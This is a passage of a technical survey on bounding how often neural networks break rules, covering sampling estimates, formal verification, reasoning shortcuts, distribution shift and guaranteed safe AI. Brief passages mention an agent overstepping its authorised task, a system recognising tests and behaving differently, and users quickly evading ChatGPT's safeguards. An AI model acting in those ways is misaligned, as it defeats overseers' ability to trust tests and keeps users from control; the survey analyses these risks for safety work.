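Suppose night scenes make up 0.1% of real driving and the network breaks the rule on 1% of them but never by day. Then V(f) is one in 100,000, and 10,000 ordinary tests would find no violation about 90% of the time. If half of the 10,000 tests use night scenes, they should find about 50 violations. Each violation has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 100,000, which equals V(f).

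The estimate can be far too low if Q misses some of the failures. If the network also failed in tunnels but the test set contained hardly any tunnel images, the 50 night violations would still make the estimate look precise. The weights can also be hard to calculate, because an engineer may know what share of driving takes place at night but not the probability of an individual image.

Language models make the weights easier to compute because they assign a probability to every answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweight them to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer to the same query. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead varies the inputs and learns a Q that concentrates on those likely to cause failures. In its experiments, models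 with accuracies above 99.9% still differed by a factor of up to 2.4 in their estimated failure rates.

Another method estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, 1,000 random prompts and found that a tenth of the answers exceeded 878 tokens. They then varied the prompts behind those answers, keeping a change only if the new answer also exceeded 878 tokens. A tenth of the answers in this second set exceeded 1,719 tokens, and a tenth of those in a third set exceeded 8,118.

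In the fourth set, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This estimate took 3,700 answers, and ordinary sampling of the same number would have found about one that long. Applying the method to a rule would require a graded score such as v(f, x), because a yes/no violation has no intermediate levels.

The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Eshra and colleagues built theirs artificially from a language model's vocabulary. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token answer was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore do not present their figures as estimates of how often such answers occur in real use. Their average estimates agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases they checked, but they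 do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains why estimates of very small probabilities are hard to check. When an event's probability is much smaller than 1/n, a sample of size n will almost always contain no cases of it, so the sample cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

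Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several methods on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They obtained reference values by running the models on about four billion random inputs, which was feasible because the models had only one to four layers. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would still occur only about four times, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%.

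Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which would give false reassurance in a safety test. One method that used the model's internal activations tended to overestimate the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu developed another that was less biased, but its errors varied more from one event to the next. Their method also assumes a particular distribution of activations, and some of the activations it generates may not correspond to any real input. Parulekar and Liu describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits.

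### Proving that a rule holds in a region

Formal verification uses a proof instead of a sample. An engineer specifies a region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most 1% in every pixel. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the network obeys the rule for every input in the region. A successful proof rules out even extremely rare violations there.

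One way to do this is to compute a range for each quantity in the network, layer by layer. If the score for "person" minus the score for "pedestrian" cannot fall below zero in the region, the network satisfies "pedestrian implies person" at every threshold. But the ranges can be too wide, because the method does not account for how quantities depend on each other. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the method gives x − x a range of −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0.

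When the ranges are too wide for the verifier to determine whether the constraint holds, it can split the region into smaller parts. If the network's units are either on or off, it can also check the two cases separately for each undecided unit. Thirty undecided units have about a billion combinations, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues applied their verifier, Reluplex, to aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Later verifiers have checked image networks with millions of weights, but mainly for tiny changes to individual images. The collision-avoidance networks have only a few inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft, so a region can cover a wide range of flight situations. A region around one photograph contains hardly any other real photographs, so its probability is close to zero.

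A proof can also contain mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a correct proof can be about a mathematical model that does not match the real system. To verify a world rule about pedestrians, an engineer would need a formal definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

### Combining a proof with tests

Let p be the probability that a new input falls in the verified region, and let V₀ be the violation rate among inputs outside it. Since the network never breaks the rule inside the region,

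V(f) = (1 − p)·V₀

Suppose p is 90% and 10,000 tests drawn from outside the region find no violations. At 95% confidence, V₀ is at most 0.03%, so V(f) is at most 0.003%. If the 10,000 tests come from the whole distribution instead, only about 1,000 fall outside the region. The limit on V₀ is then 0.3%, and the limit on V(f) is 0.03%, the same as without verification. The other 9,000 tests add no information because they fall inside the verified region, where violations are already ruled out.

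An engineer would have to record about 100,000 scenes of ordinary driving to obtain 10,000 outside the verified region. Testing the network on all 100,000 would give the same limit of 0.003% without verification. The proof therefore reduces recording only if the engineer can produce scenes outside the region directly and in realistic proportions. It can also reduce labelling when the test measures prediction error, because only scenes outside the region need labels.

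Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, combine verification with Hoeffding's bound. They weight the bound for each possible number of tests outside the verified region by the probability of that number. For 100 tests with an observed error of 5%, they calculate that verifying a region containing 21% of the probability halves the bound.

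This seems too optimistic, because their formula treats the observed error as fixed, although it varies from sample to sample. If 21 of the 100 tests fall inside the region and we apply Hoeffding's bound to the other 79, the term added to the observed error drops by only 11%, from 0.122 to 0.109. When the tests show no errors, even their own formula gives almost no gain, because it multiplies the error probability δ by 1 − pⁿ, which is practically 1 for p = 90% and 10,000 tests.

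Walker and Lomuscio also derive a simpler formula, but its limit can be too low more often than δ, the allowed failure probability. Suppose the verified region has half the probability and the network is wrong on every input outside it. With 10,000 tests and a δ of one in a million, the limit is too low with a probability of about nine in a million. The proof assumes that a test inside the region contributes no sampling error, but such a test records zero error, which is below the network's average and so lowers the observed error.

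The paper contains no experiments on a real network. A plain-language summary, *Tightening the Verification of PAC Bounds using Formal Verification Results*, acknowledges that the practical benefit remains to be seen. It suggests that researchers verify regions with more probability rather than merely larger ones.

In practice, the engineer also has to estimate p. Walker and Lomuscio propose using a Clopper–Pearson limit from a separate sample. If 9,000 of 10,000 unlabelled scenes fall in the region, p is at least about 89.5% with 95% confidence. The limit of 0.003% then rises only to 0.0031%, but the combined confidence falls to about 90%, because either limit could be wrong.

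Without tests outside the region, a proof gives V(f) ≤ 1 − p. To show by sampling that p is at least 99.9999%, an engineer would need about three million scenes that all fall in the region, as many as testing the network directly would take. A proof avoids this requirement only if it covers every possible input, as it does for a constraint layer, or if the engineer knows the region's probability without sampling.

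## When the rule is obeyed but its terms are misread

A constraint layer can enforce "pedestrian ahead implies brake" on every possible image. But the rule refers to the network's own "pedestrian ahead" label, so it has no effect when the network misses the pedestrian.

### Splitting the unsafe scenes

Call a scene unsafe if a pedestrian is ahead and the network does not brake. If the network reports the pedestrian in such a scene, it breaks the output rule, which happens with probability at most V(f). If it doesn't report the pedestrian, it has missed one. Therefore

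P(pedestrian ahead, no braking) ≤ V(f) + P(pedestrian ahead, not reported)

With a constraint layer, V(f) is zero, but if the network misses a pedestrian in 2% of scenes, up to 2% of scenes can still be unsafe. The share is lower if the network sometimes brakes in those scenes for another reason, such as a red light.

This 2% is a share of all scenes, not of pedestrians. If a pedestrian is ahead in 5% of scenes, missing one in 2% of scenes means missing 40% of the pedestrians.

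A constraint layer may not reduce the number of unsafe scenes. Suppose that in 1% of scenes the raw network correctly reports a pedestrian but fails to brake. If the layer switches on the brake, those scenes become safe. If it deletes the pedestrian report instead, V(f) also falls to zero, but the miss rate rises by one percentage point and the car still doesn't brake.

A bound on the miss rate requires labelled scenes. If the network misses a pedestrian in 200 of 10,000 labelled test scenes, the exact binomial upper limit on the miss rate is about 2.2% with 95% confidence, and adding ten million unlabelled scenes would not lower that limit.

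With these labels, the engineer can also count the unsafe scenes directly. This gives a tighter limit, because it leaves out missed pedestrians for whom the network braked anyway. The split still helps the engineer decide what to improve. If the network breaks the rule in 0.03% of scenes and misses pedestrians in 2%, better rule enforcement can achieve very little.

### Obeying the rule by reporting nothing

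"A implies B" is true whenever A is false, so a network that never reports a pedestrian trivially satisfies the braking rule in every scene. Its violation rate is zero, and its miss rate is the share of scenes with a pedestrian ahead.

Penalty training can push a network towards this solution. Suppose the network gives "pedestrian ahead" a probability of p = 0.3 and "brake" a probability of q = 0.1. The semantic loss is −ln(1 − p(1 − q)). At these values, it falls at a rate of 1.23 as p decreases and 0.41 as q increases. A training step therefore pushes p down three times as strongly as it pushes q up.

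If training adjusted p and q directly and used only this loss, p² − (1 − q)² would stay constant. If p started at 0.3 and q at 0.1, p would reach zero when q had risen only to 0.15. If p started at 0.95 and q at 0.1, the network would learn to brake instead. The starting values determine how the network comes to obey the rule, and they may have nothing to do with whether a pedestrian is there.

Belle and colleagues summarise a talk by Zsolt Zombori about a bias of this kind. He reported that training with constraints can fail to explore the alternative ways of satisfying them, and that the result depends too heavily on the network's initial state.

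### Learning both halves of the rule

*Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem using handwritten digits. The researchers removed the labels from all the sixes in the training data and instead gave the network the rule "if the rotated image is a 9, the original is a 6", since a 6 looks like a 9 when turned upside down.

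| Training method | Rule obeyed on sixes | Sixes recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4% | 0% | 89.4% |
| Semantic loss | 97.0% | 0% | 85.5% |
| DL2, an earlier penalty method | 91.3% | 0% | 89.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 98.9% | 97.7% | 98.8% |

The semantic loss reduced the violation rate on sixes from 72.6% to 3.0%, but the network still recognised no sixes. It satisfied the rule only by no longer classifying upside-down sixes as nines, and its overall accuracy fell by about four points. The accuracy column appears to cover all ten digits, since a network that recognises no sixes would score zero on sixes alone.

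The new method rewrites "A implies B" as "not A, or B" and gives each part a cost S, which is zero when that part is true. The combined cost is

τ·S(not A) + (1 − τ)·S(B)

where τ is a weight between 0 and 1 that training adjusts along with the network. A penalty equal to the smaller of the two costs would train only the part that is already closer to being true. Because τ changes gradually, both parts influence the network before the weight settles on one of them. The method also sets the overall weight of the penalty during training, so the engineer does not have to choose ρ.

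The labelled nines probably helped, because they taught the network what the first half of the rule refers to.

Li and colleagues then tested the networks on digits from a different collection, USPS. The networks trained with the semantic loss, DL2 and the new method all obeyed the rule on 98.8% of sixes, so a test of the violation rate could not have distinguished between them. However, the semantic loss and DL2 networks recognised 0% of the sixes, while the network trained with the new method recognised 75.2%. The three networks' overall accuracies were 48.7%, 69.9% and 80.2% respectively, compared with 82.1% for a network trained with all the labels.

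The method does not guarantee low violation rates. In predicting shortest distances in a network of points, it raised the share of outputs that obeyed the rules from 43.9% to 69.0%, so nearly a third still broke them.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also use every part of a rule but attach the wrong meaning to its terms. This can happen in systems that identify concepts in an image, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and then apply a rule to them to get a label, such as "stop". Labelling every concept is expensive, so engineers often train these systems on the final labels alone.

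In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible but uses concepts that differ from the true ones. They argue that the method of Li and colleagues does not directly address this problem, because it spreads probability over all concepts that satisfy the rule, including those with the wrong meaning.

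*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example in which a network has to read images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data pair each 0 with a 3 and each 1 with a 2, and the only label is that the two digits add up to 3. Assume that the network gives all images of the same digit the same answer and uses each of the four answers for exactly one digit.

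The network can read 0 as any of the four digits, which fixes its reading of 3. It can then read 1 as either of the two remaining digits, which fixes its reading of 2. So 4 × 2 = 8 readings fit the data, and seven of them are shortcuts. The last column shows the sum each reading would give for a new pair, a 0 and a 1.

| Reads 0 as | Reads 1 as | Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Sum for 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
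| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

All eight readings have zero training loss and satisfy the rule on every training pair, but six of them give the wrong sum for the new pair. If the network may give several digits the same answer, 16 readings fit the data.

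Shortcuts can exist even when the training data contain every possible combination of concepts. Suppose a car must stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian. When neither is present, the network must predict neither. In each of the other three situations, it can predict a red light, a pedestrian or both, and the car will still stop. This gives 3³ = 27 ways to map situations to predictions that satisfy the rule, only one of which is correct. One of the others labels every pedestrian as a red light.

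Marconato and colleagues give a general formula for such counts. Let g be a combination of true concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the function that computes the label from the concepts. The number of solutions is the number of functions α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

If this number is one, the labels determine the concepts, at least among solutions that give a definite answer for each g.

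### When the labels determine the concepts

In their survey of reasoning shortcuts, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain why more data may not help. If the network can represent any function and two different combinations of concepts lead to the same label, then it can represent a solution that outputs the second combination wherever the correct solution outputs the first. This leaves every label unchanged, so it fits even an infinite training set perfectly.

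For such an unrestricted network, the intended concepts are identifiable only if each final label can come from just one combination of concepts, in which case the final labels already contain as much information as concept labels would.

Restricting the network can prevent it from misreading the concepts. Consider three yes/no concepts and a label that records whether the number of yeses is odd. An unrestricted network can report each of the eight combinations as any of the four with the same label, so 4⁸ = 65,536 mappings fit the labels. If the network has to apply the same function to each concept separately, only the correct mapping fits. Reversing all three answers, for example, would turn an odd number of yeses into an even one.

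The 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues support this. They trained three kinds of system on this task until they had 30 nearly optimal networks of each kind, and every network had learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two digits, between 83% and 100% of the networks learned a shortcut, even though the training data contained every pair of digits. No network learned a shortcut on either task when its design forced it to handle each concept separately.

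In 2023, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth studied a related problem in which a learner sees several inputs and a single signal computed from their hidden labels, such as a sum. According to Takemura and colleagues, Wang et al.'s "M-unambiguity" property characterises when this signal uniquely determines the labels. For example, if two images show the same digit and their labels sum to 8, a network that reads both images the same way must read each as a 4 to match the sum.

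Takemura and colleagues ask whether a set of rules leaves only one solution. They prove that it can do so only if swapping two concepts never turns one valid solution into another, but a counterexample shows that this condition is not sufficient. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say only that each digit is one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. The network can read the images as (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1). All three readings obey the rules, but no swap of two digits turns one into another.

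They also prove that deciding whether a shortcut exists is as hard in general as deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula has a solution. In practice, a solver can often find shortcuts quickly. On eight benchmarks, the search took about half a second or less. When the network had to use each concept exactly once, two benchmarks had no shortcuts, while both driving benchmarks reached the search limit of 10,000. However, the driving searches used only a few artificial examples, and the full training data would add constraints that could leave fewer shortcuts.

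### What it costs to supply the meaning

In the example with eight solutions, telling the network which images show a 0 leaves two solutions, and then also telling it which show a 1 leaves only the correct one. With k shortcuts and r possible answers per label, Takemura and colleagues prove that any method needs at least log(k + 1)/log(r) such labels, rounded up, which is two in this example. In the worst case, a learner may need a label for every concept on which the solutions disagree.

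These numbers assume that the network gives the same output for all images of the same digit, so that one label is enough to identify the whole group. Checking that assumption requires a labelled test sample and an ordinary error bound, as does bounding the rate of missed pedestrians.

On the driving benchmark BDD-OIA, a repair procedure had to fix the meaning of all 21 concepts to eliminate every shortcut. On another driving benchmark with 21 concepts, Takemura and colleagues report that the procedure had not succeeded after 100 steps. This is puzzling because each step fixes a new concept, and 21 steps should therefore be enough.

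Marconato and colleagues trained a system on real BDD-OIA images to choose among four driving actions. It inferred the actions from the 21 concepts and was guaranteed to obey its safety rules, such as never stopping and moving forward at the same time. The table gives its F1 scores out of 100.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
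| With concept labels and an entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The entropy term encourages the network to use all values of each concept about equally often. Concept labels improved the concept score by 21 points but reduced the action score by three. The concepts remained poor partly because the labels contained mistakes. In many scenes where the correct action was to turn left, the annotations marked the concepts needed for that action as absent.

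A second task can replace some concept labels. In the example with eight solutions, if the training data also include the product of each pair, the values assigned to 0 and 3 must multiply to 0, and those assigned to 1 and 2 must multiply to 2. This leaves four solutions. In an experiment with three pairs of digits, networks trained only on sums had a concept score of about zero. Training on both sums and products raised it to between 98 and 100.

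Other remedies were less reliable. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained the three systems on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. The systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but below 1 on the digits. Adding concept labels raised the digit score to 21.5 for one system and had almost no effect on the other two. Adding both concept labels and an entropy term brought the scores to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6.

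### Why the bounds cannot tell these solutions apart

All 27 solutions in the driving example have a true violation rate and a true label error of zero. A tighter bound on either quantity therefore cannot show which solution a network has learned, and neither can a larger sample without concept labels. A PAC-Bayes prior might give one solution a lower bound than another, but the bound would still limit only violations or label errors.

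Marconato and colleagues conclude in their survey that shortcuts are not a problem if a user needs only accurate labels that obey the rule, and if conditions stay the same. For example, a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops for both.

The problem appears when someone reuses the concepts under a different rule. Marconato and colleagues (2023) give the example of an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance drives on when pedestrians are ahead. It still obeys the new rule as applied to its own concepts, so its measured violation rate remains zero.

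Measuring violations and missed pedestrians separately would reveal this danger before the change. Suppose a pedestrian is ahead in 5% of scenes, and the network reports every such pedestrian as a red light. Under the original rule, no scene is unsafe and the violation rate is zero, but the miss rate is 5%. Under the ambulance rule, up to 5% of emergency scenes can be unsafe if pedestrians are equally common in them.

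Formal verification has the same weakness if it relies on learned concepts. To prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, a verifier can use a trained network to define "pedestrian". If that network has learned a shortcut, the verifier will check a different property from the one the engineer intended, according to the survey. A shortcut can also make explanations misleading, for example when the car stops for a pedestrian but the stated reason is a red light.

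### Rules that nobody can write in full

People can at least agree in most scenes on whether a pedestrian is there when the rule is "pedestrian ahead implies brake", but some requirements have no complete formal definition. Belle and colleagues summarise a talk in which Julien Girard-Satabin of the French Atomic Energy Commission included a system's intended goal among the things engineers cannot formalise. In another talk, Pierre-Jean Meyer identified writing formal specifications as one of the main obstacles to certifying AI for railways.

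One such requirement applies to language-model agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running programs or sending messages. An agent should stay within the task its user has authorised. No program can compute the full set of actions C(x) that this permits, because the permission depends on what the user meant. Engineers can enforce a narrower written rule, for instance that the agent may change files in only one folder and write only to listed addresses. The earlier split then becomes

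P(agent exceeds its task) ≤ V(f) + P(agent exceeds its task while obeying the written rule)

Software that blocks forbidden actions can make V(f) zero. The agent might still send a confidential file to a listed address, which the written rule allows but the user never authorised.

To measure how often an agent exceeds its task, reviewers must judge what each authorisation covered, and they can miss failures. If they find none in 3,000 independent runs, the rate of failures they would notice is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. If they notice only half of all failures, the upper limit on the true rate is 0.2%. Estimating the share they notice requires a separate set of runs whose correct verdicts are already known.

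## From a violation rate to a claim of safety in use

If a network obeys its rules in all of 10,000 independent test scenes, an engineer can report that V(f) is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence. A company that wants to put the network in a car needs to know how often it will cause harm, and estimating that from V(f) requires several further assumptions.

### What the 95% means

The 95% describes the test procedure. A network with a violation rate above 0.03% passes a test of 10,000 scenes at most 5% of the time. A network that has passed is not necessarily 95% likely to be within the limit, because that probability also depends on which networks engineers submit to the test.

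Suppose engineers test 1,000 networks, of which 990 have a violation rate of 0.04% and ten never break the rule. About 18 of the 990 pass by luck and all ten of the others pass, so nearly two thirds of the networks that pass exceed the limit. If instead 990 never broke the rule and ten had the 0.04% rate, fewer than one in 5,000 of the networks that pass would exceed the limit.

The violation rate is also an average, so it can be low even if the network always breaks the rule in some group of scenes, like the night scenes in the earlier example. With V(f) at 0.03%, the network could break the rule every time in a group that makes up 0.03% of all scenes, such as wheelchair users crossing at night. Testing 10,000 scenes from that group and finding no violations would lower the limit on the group's own violation rate to 0.03%, but the engineer has to identify the group before testing it.

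### Scale and severity

A fleet that makes a million decisions a day at a violation rate of 0.03% breaks the rule 300 times a day on average, or about 110,000 times a year. The true number may be much lower, since 0.03% is an upper limit. The violations may also come in clusters, for instance 9,000 on one foggy day a month and none on other days.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time, so the test supports their conclusion with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles.

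Safety engineers usually set a tolerable rate of hazards per hour, so they have to convert the violation rate to an hourly rate. A car that meets a new scene every ten seconds makes 360 decisions an hour, so a violation rate of 0.03% allows about 0.11 violations an hour. If one violation in 1,000 leads to a collision, the limit is about one collision per 9,300 hours of driving. The figure of one in 1,000 needs separate evidence, because V(f) doesn't measure how often violations lead to collisions.

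V(f) counts a trivial violation and a fatal one equally. A risk-weighted loss gives each violation a weight, for example 1 for needless braking on an empty road and 10,000 for hitting a pedestrian. After 10,000 tests without a violation, the limit on the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.03%, or 3 per decision. This limit assumes that every violation the test could have missed is fatal, so the weights alone don't make it more informative about rare disasters.

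Weights help more when all the violations found in the test are minor. Suppose the test finds 100 cases of needless braking and no collisions. The limit on the overall violation rate is 1.2%, and treating every violation as potentially fatal gives an expected cost of up to about 120. If we split the error probability between the two kinds of violation and limit each separately, the limits are about 1.2% for needless braking and 0.037% for collisions. The limit on the expected cost then falls to about 3.7.

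A regulator can also set a separate limit for each level of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "societal risk curve", which gives the number of events of each magnitude that society will accept per year. For self-driving cars, they suggest a "rulebook" that ranks the rules by priority.

### When the inputs change

All of these numbers assume that the car meets the same distribution of scenes as the test. Let P be the test distribution and Q the distribution in use, and suppose that no input is more than w times as likely under Q as under P. With v(f, x) as the probability of a forbidden output on input x,

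V under Q = Σ Q(x)·v(f, x) ≤ Σ w·P(x)·v(f, x) = w · (V under P)

With w = 100, the limit of 0.03% becomes 3%, and the violation rate can reach it. For example, if the network breaks the rule in every snow scene and in no others, and snow makes up 0.03% of the test scenes but 3% of the scenes in a new region, the violation rate in that region is 3%.

An engineer can calculate w if only the mix of known conditions changes. If the share of snow rises from 1% to 20% and nothing else becomes more than 20 times as likely, w is 20 and the limit is 0.6%. This assumes that snowy scenes in the new region look like snowy scenes in the old one. In general, w is the largest ratio over all possible images, and a sample may not contain the images that produce it.

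For a new kind of input, P(x) is zero and w is infinite. A new camera lens could make every image new in this sense, even on the same streets. If only a share q of inputs is new, the worst case is that the network breaks the rule on all of them, so

V under Q ≤ q + w · (V under P)

where w now covers only the familiar inputs. With q = 1% and w = 2, the limit is 1.06%, and nearly all of it comes from the new inputs. Testing more scenes from the old distribution hardly lowers it.

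Putting a system into use can change the inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once used to them. They recommend monitors that check during driving whether the test's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system if they don't. A monitor that recognised 90% of new inputs would reduce q from 1% to 0.1% if the backup obeyed the rule.

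Aviation guidance deals with this problem by tying approval to a stated operating domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes in its concept paper on machine learning that a function approved for one airport may need a new approval for another. The developer may then reuse some earlier evidence but has to collect data for the new conditions and again meet most of the objectives for training and checking the model.

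### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker can choose inputs that make the network fail. If the network breaks the rule on one scene in a billion, V(f) is 10⁻⁹, but an attacker who finds such a scene and keeps presenting it raises the violation rate in use to 100%. Searching for a failure can be much faster than waiting for one to occur by chance. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

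Learning theory can bound the violation rate under attack if the attacker's options are known. Let U(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the attacker can produce, such as all images that differ from x by at most 1% in every pixel. The robust violation rate is the probability that the network breaks the rule on at least one version in U(x) of a new input x. If a verifier proves that the network obeys the rule on every version in U(x) for each of 10,000 fresh inputs x, the robust violation rate is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence.

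Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) studied how much data a learner needs to keep its robust prediction error low in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*. They consider classes of yes/no functions and use a stricter version of the VC dimension: the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while giving the same answer to all altered versions of each input. This number is never larger than the ordinary VC dimension and can be zero when the VC dimension is infinite.

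If some function in the class makes no robust errors, the number of labelled examples that suffices is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

( d + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

where d is the stricter dimension and ε the allowed robust error. The learner also needs as many unlabelled examples as an ordinary learner would need labelled ones. For some classes, this replaces an arbitrarily large labelled sample with a small one of fixed size. As with other savings in labels, this matters mainly for world rules.

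The guarantee is weaker when every function in the class makes some robust errors. If the best function has a robust error of 2%, the method guarantees only that the learner's robust error is at most about 6%. Attias and colleagues prove that no learner with so few labels can always get below about 3%. They also show that the learner may have to return a function from outside the class.

These results hold only for the set U(x) that the engineer wrote down. An attacker who puts a misleading sign beside the road changes the image by far more than 1% per pixel, so neither the proof nor the theory covers this attack.

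### Decisions that affect later inputs

A driving network's output affects its next input. If the network steers slightly to the left, the next image shows the road from further left. Tests on recorded footage can't measure this effect, because the next frame is the same whatever the network does.

Suppose the network breaks the rule in 0.03% of scenes while the car is in its lane, and that the first violation moves the car to a position that never appeared in the training data, where the network breaks the rule in every scene. In an hour-long drive of 360 scenes, the expected number of violations is about 19. If violations did not affect later scenes, it would be 0.11. In this example, the expected number grows roughly with the square of the length of the drive, as long as a violation during the drive is unlikely.

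One remedy is to treat each whole drive as a single sample, which the version of Pick-to-Learn for control problems can do. If the network completes 10,000 independent one-hour drives without a violation, we can be 95% confident that it breaks the rule in at most 0.03% of such drives. This bound includes the effect of the network's own steering, but it requires 10,000 hours of driving and applies only to that network under the conditions of those drives.

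Control theory offers another kind of limit, which uses a model of how the car moves. Let B be a function of the car's state that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Suppose the controller chooses its actions so that B never rises on average from one step to the next. Then

P(the car ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ B(starting state)

The proof stops each drive when the car first reaches an unsafe state. The average of B is still at most its starting value, and B is at least 1 at the end of every drive stopped this way, so Markov's inequality gives the limit. If B starts at 0.001, the car has at most a 0.1% chance of ever becoming unsafe, however long the drive. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan of a British research programme, includes functions of this type among the certificates that neural networks could learn and a small program could then check.

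The limit depends on how accurate the model of the car and its surroundings is. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is always safe according to the model is then safe for n real steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.03%, this lower bound is 90% after 360 steps and 5% after 10,000.

Researchers therefore want to measure the errors of learned models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes predictive models of the environment that a program can also analyse formally. It cites methods that measure how far a simplified model departs from the original. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the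 model is updated.

### What a guarantee for every input removes

A constraint layer, or a proof that covers all possible inputs, guarantees that the output satisfies the constraint on every input. The violation rate is then zero in every group, a million decisions a day produce no violations, and no change of distribution or choice of input can cause one. The guarantee does not need the 95% confidence level, because it does not depend on a sample. A proof for a limited region gives this guarantee only for inputs inside the region, and an attacker can choose an input outside it.

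An attacker can still make the network misread a scene. If a sticker on a pedestrian's coat stops the network from detecting the pedestrian, the constraint layer will not trigger braking for that pedestrian. The written rule may also leave out other dangers.

A sequence of allowed outputs can also end in an accident. For example, if a rule limits each increase in speed to 5 km/h, a car can obey it at every step and still enter a bend too fast to stay on the road. To prevent this, the rule would have to forbid any action that leaves the car with no safe way to continue. The constraint layer could do this by permitting only actions that do not raise B on average, but the guarantee would then depend on the model of the car again.

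### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend quantitative guarantees from a network's outputs to their effects on the world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

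They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in advanced AI, because a system could recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. On their 0-to-10 scale of verification methods, tests on randomly varied scenes reach level 3, while strong guarantees start at level 8. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of civil engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

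Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) disputes that comparison, arguing that engineers' models of bridges and buildings give estimates of failure rates, whereas a proof applies only to a system of symbols. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to Dickson, Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounts for about 20% of that risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

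Dickson also considers a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it cannot produce anything harmful. Such a proof would require a model of how a new virus affects the human body. In 2022, simulating one minimal cell for 20 minutes was about the most researchers could do, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would have to establish that it describes the machine delivered, with no hidden changes.

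A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that this argument attacks a straw man, because the proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens. The 2024 paper supports both readings. It lists machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the easier early goals, but a later example is a system that bounds the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence. Dickson's objection is strong against this later goal but weak against the earlier one.

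In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for current verification tools. He adds that using a world model still requires someone to show that it matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

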